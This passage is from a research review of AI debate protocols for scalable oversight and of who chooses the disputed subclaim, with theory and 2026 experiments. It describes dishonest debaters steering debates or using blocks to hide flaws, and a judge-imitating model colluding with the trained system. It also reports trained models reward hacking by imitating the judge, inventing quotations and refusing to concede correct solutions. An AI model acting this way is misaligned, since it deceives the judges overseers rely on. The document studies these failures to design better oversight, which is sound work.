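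They work through a similar case with a search. A program has to find any one marked entry in a list, and one half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other. A program that looks at random returns an entry from the fuller half 75% of the time, so even an honest answer gives some information about which half is fuller. A program that knows which half is fuller can strengthen the hint by looking there more often, and every answer it returns is still correct.

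This matters when choosing a subclaim because the judge may later rule on a related one. Someone who has just seen several rusted bolts may more readily accept that the owner neglected the bridge. Holland and colleagues did not measure such an effect on people.

Their proposed check compares a debater's probabilities with the judge's and looks for deviations that persist over several rounds. Under this check, a debater in their model who reports without bias still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, while one whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Because the check only compares probabilities, it would not catch a debater who reports accurate probabilities about a slanted selection of claims.

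### Blocking claims

The safety case sketch suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. It does not work out a procedure, but the three disputed claims show how blocking could help. If each debater may block one claim, the honest challenger blocks the one about error handling and the defender blocks the one about the version number. That leaves the claim about the feature, which the judge gets wrong 10% of the time. This is better than either the coin toss or the random draw.

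But a dishonest debater can also use a block to hide a lie. In the original pull request example, only the subclaim about the library is false, so the challenger has nothing else to dispute. If the defender can block that subclaim, the debate ends without the judge hearing about the flaw. If only the challenger may block, a dishonest challenger can block the subclaim that an honest defender needs to prove. Someone has to limit blocks and decide what the verdict should be when a blocked claim is essential to the argument.

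Developers also need to know how often judges are systematically wrong, and the sketch proposes trial debates to find out. In subjects such as mathematics, developers could compare the judges' rulings with known answers, though judges might do worse in other subjects. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases, but they would miss unknown ones. No one knows how low the error rate has to be, either.

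A model that imitates human judges during training adds another source of error. The sketch's main worry is that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. The sketch avoids some of the difficulty by considering only questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where its authors expect people to be less biased. The authors still expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

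### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 proposal limits how much a challenger can block and lets him supply the answers to the questions he rejects. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The challenger chooses a classifier *R*, a rule that marks every possible question as rejected (1) or accepted (0). If the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, the challenger may replace the judge's answer with his own. He can reject only a limited share of questions:

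Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

An honest challenger uses this power to correct the judge, for instance by rejecting the question about error handling and giving the right answer instead. A dishonest challenger can use it to replace correct answers with false ones, so an honest defender needs an argument that survives any set of errors within the limit. According to UK AISI, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win if and only if such an argument exists.

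The rule protects against false answers but also rejects some true ones. If every step of an argument has to be right, a dishonest challenger can defeat it by rewriting a single answer. To defeat the three-level argument from 99 papers, he would have to rewrite 4,913. Even so, that argument is safe only when ε is below about 0.5%, assuming μ gives all the argument's leaves the same weight.

The judge's error rate depends on the choice of μ, which could describe the questions people normally answer or the ones trained debaters bring to the judge. If people are wrong about 1% of normal questions, debaters might learn to bring almost only those questions, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time even though the 1% figure was accurate. Developers may not know the normal distribution, but they can observe which questions trained debaters bring. But those questions depend on the selection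 rule. In the three-claim example, the same judge is wrong 5% of the time if the honest debater chooses and 40% if the dishonest one does.

A commenter on the post gave a related example using the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose the judge can answer this for any program, and μ covers all programs evenly. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so a dishonest challenger could change the answers to all the relevant ones. An honest defender would then struggle unless she could prove the answer without the judge. The example assumes that the challenger picks his classifier after seeing the main question, and the commenter asked whether this was right. In the more detailed version of the protocol, it is.

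In that version, a copy of the challenger replaces the classifier, which would be too large to write down. Developers save the copy, named Cliff, at the start and ask it whether to reject each question. They reset it after every answer, as in cross-examination, and test it on questions drawn from μ to make sure it does not reject too many.

Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions to reject anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. Irving considered building up Cliff's decisions as the debate goes deeper, but did not know how, because different branches can lead to the same question. It is also unclear how well the rule works when the debaters have limited computing power.

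Another commenter asked how anyone could check ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the judge's. Someone replied that developers could give some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, and compare the judge's answers with theirs. This works only where more effort produces more accurate answers, and only if developers know μ. Another suggestion, which its proposer admitted wasn't ideal, was to raise ε until the system could no longer make progress, then lower it a little. Developers would learn how much overruling the system can tolerate, but the judge might be wrong more often than that.

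## Experiments with language models

No experiment published by October 2026 appears to have run the same debates under different rules for choosing the disputed subclaim. In most experiments, the models argue for a fixed number of rounds and the judge then rules on the whole exchange, so the debate never narrows to a subclaim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the debaters defend assigned statements for three rounds and may not concede. One small study has had models recurse on subclaims. The rest of the evidence about who should choose the subclaim is indirect.

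### Recursion with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The defender's main claim was that one of the options was correct. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

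Guan and Hou updated the challenger in every round of training and the defender in every fifth round, which fits the advice to let the challenger adapt faster. They trained the challenger to match the judge's ruling on each subclaim. This is more help than it would get in the original protocol, where the judge rules only on the last subclaim.

Neither debater learned much. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the defender's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The challenger put every probability near 50%, although it had access to the passage.

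A defender who faces such a challenger doesn't need to choose well. Under the scoring that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed, she would gain about half a point from any leaf whose truth she was sure of. The study is therefore weak evidence about which subclaims a capable defender would pick. Its abstract mentions strategies that exploit the challenger's weaknesses, but the defender's outputs barely differed from the untrained model's, so there is little sign that she learned any strategy. Guan and Hou also call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, which is hard to support with models that could not write coherent subclaims. They describe a second version that differs only in that the challenger picks the subclaim, but they report no results for it.

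Other researchers have had trouble with deeper trees too. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations a scientific paper doesn't state. Five models act as skeptics, each raising objections backed by quotations, and another model answers on behalf of the paper's authors. The developers expanded the tree by only one level because going deeper found few additional limitations and made the results much less precise.

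In both cases, models struggled to produce good claims to choose from. Li and colleagues would penalise bad lists, but Guan and Hou did not, so their defender could list redundant or irrelevant subclaims.

### One critic and one objection

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a much simpler exchange with more capable models. The tasks were 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debates, the same model also played a critic, saying whether the solution was right and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct.

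The baseline was open consultancy, in which the solution's author argues for it and there is no critic. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
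|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and the researchers consider that figure the safer estimate.

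Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as a judge who saw only the solution, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's statement instead of checking it. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show whether the failure of one alone would prevent a gain. The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

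Where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges in these pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

In this format the critic alone decides which part of the solution to attack. The results support leaving the choice to a challenger who knows more than the judge and can name something checkable, such as an input on which the program fails. A challenger who knows no more than the judge adds little by choosing. If the judge only reports what each side said, whether the judge believes the challenger matters more than which point the challenger picks.

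The result for rebuttals is weaker evidence about recursion because the judge could already see the whole solution, so there was nothing for a second round to narrow down.

These critics also had no reason to mislead anyone, because they could agree with the solution and both sides could win. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the same research, the researchers accepted a commenter's point that their form of debate is not adversarial. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own score. A judge who relies so heavily on an honest critic may rely just as heavily on a dishonest one, which the experiment did not test.

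### What critics learn to attack

A critic rewarded only when the other side loses has a reason to look for points that confuse the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind used that incentive to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both the author of a solution and its critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the author's final answer was right. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

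Without a critic, about 90% of the author model's solutions contained remarks imitating the judge or an opponent before a third of training was complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, versus 72.6% without one, and then held up much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The researchers consider the steadier accuracy more important than the two extra points, because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

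These results came from debates with a 150-word limit on each critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also warn that a limit this tight can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Most of the exploits had little to do with the choice of topic. Against the ordinary judge, the critic ended up with two main strategies. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, as a critic should, or it quibbled about the problem's wording, for instance whether it referred to real or complex numbers. Quibbling steers the dispute to a point with no clear answer. It sometimes won the critic a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic often convinced the deliberately weakened judge by inventing quotations from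 the solution, falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem, and putting its claims in bold or capital letters.

However, the set-up left little room for steering. The critic had one short turn, and the verdict depended on the final answer, whichever step the critic attacked. A judge who agreed that a step was wrong still had to work out whether the answer was right, which, according to the paper, removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. The lack of steering is therefore weak evidence about recursive debates, where a debater has much more to gain from choosing the disputed subclaim well.

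The researchers tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding reduced its reward. An instruction to pick only the subclaim it believes to be false would probably fail in the same way, so developers would have to enforce a selection rule through scoring or software. In a separate test, the researchers used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. An honest challenger may therefore be able to tell which side is right and still not find an objection that persuades the judge.

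Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* comes closer to isolating the choice of objection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker model, acting as judge, scored each pair. The researchers could then compare a critic that gives a random critique with one that picks, out of ten, the critique that most lowers the judge's score for the solution. Adding a critic generally made the winning solutions more accurate, but letting it pick the most damaging critique instead of a random one made no measurable difference.

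This could mean that it hardly matters which objection a critic raises, but the experiment is too small to establish that. It covered 28 questions, and accuracy on some of them was already too high for a better critic to improve much. The critiques differed in wording as well as in the point they attacked. To save money, the researchers turned off the critic's private reasoning, so it often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. Arcadia Alignment is particularly interested in testing protocols that split a problem into simpler subclaims.

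### Judges who ask and debaters who cooperate

The judge can also influence which subclaim is disputed. In experiments with people that Julian Michael and colleagues published in 2023, judges could ask questions, which gave them some control over what was discussed. Shah and colleagues summarise the result by saying that debate succeeded with skilled human debaters but failed when GPT-4 replaced them. The same experiments included consultancies, in which only one person argued for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This suggests that judges may not know what to ask even when they are free to ask anything.

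Anthropic (2023) described similar debates, in which two debaters and a judge share a single conversation. Its researchers chose not to use a tree of claims or ask the judge to focus on one crux. They expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle and others perhaps impossible. More recently, Elasky and colleagues tried letting a model judge ask questions between rounds. They saw no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests and dropped the feature.

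In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the crux together. The models start with different answers to an expert-level question. In each turn, both identify the point where their arguments diverge, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the models had to defend fixed sides.

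The better result may not come from a better crux, because when the two models agree, the judge usually accepts their shared answer. The paper's analysis shows that accuracy then depends mainly on the models and hardly at all on the judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they expect both methods to be vulnerable to a dishonest model, which is the case selection rules are meant to handle.

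### Varying only the selection rule

A decisive experiment would keep the questions, debaters and judge the same and change only the rule for choosing the disputed subclaim. It would need questions with known answers and checkable subclaims, such as pull requests with planted bugs. The researchers would write one tree of subclaims for each pull request and reuse it under every rule. They would include both safe and unsafe changes, because a rule that exposes false answers might also reject true ones.

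Before any debate, the judge would rule on every leaf after reading an argument from each side. A tree with four subclaims at each of three levels has 64 leaves, so 20 rulings on each would take 1,280 rulings per question. This is affordable, since judging added only about $3 per question to Arcadia Alignment's method, in which about 52,500 calls to the debating model cost about $500 per question. Guan and Hou also recommend checking that the judge's rulings on leaves are stable before any training.

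Researchers would use the rulings to predict how often each rule should produce a wrong verdict, as in the earlier example with three disputed claims, and the debates would show whether real debaters behave that way. Choosing the subclaim gives dishonest debaters little power if they reach leaves that the judge gets wrong no more often than a random draw does, and a lot if they consistently find such leaves.

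The researchers would have to measure the chosen leaves again with new rulings. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time on every leaf, and each of 64 leaves gets 20 rulings, at least one leaf will usually show eight or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 40%. A debater who picked that leaf would seem to have found a weak point, even though the judge is equally reliable on every leaf.

The number of debates an experiment needs depends on which rules it compares. About 20 debates under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 40% wrong verdicts in the three-claim example. Detecting the gap between the random draw (18.3%) and the coin toss (22.5%) with the same chance would require about 1,500 debates under each, though using the same questions for both should reduce this number.

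Experiments should test each rule for choosing the subclaim with a challenger who knows where the bug is and with one who doesn't. If the challenger knows, wrong verdicts come from the judge's errors and from steering the choice of subclaim. If not, some also come from the challenger's failure to find the bug, as in an obfuscated argument.

A finding of no effect would mean little unless the dishonest debater is good at steering the debate. Researchers could let the debater try every branch against the judge and keep the most successful one, much as Arcadia Alignment selected critiques. They could also use planning software like the system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025). That system builds a tree of possible arguments before the debate, scores each claim on how well it attacks or supports others, and looks further ahead when more rounds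 remain.

In a second stage, the debaters would write their own lists, since a defender who knows the selection rule can write a list to suit it. Comparing the results with those from the fixed trees would show how much of her influence comes from writing the list and how much from choosing from it.

Prover-estimator debate and the weighted lottery need a different comparison, because neither guarantees a reliable verdict from one debate. Researchers should give every rule the same number of rulings from the judge on each question and compare how well the rules separate true answers from false ones.
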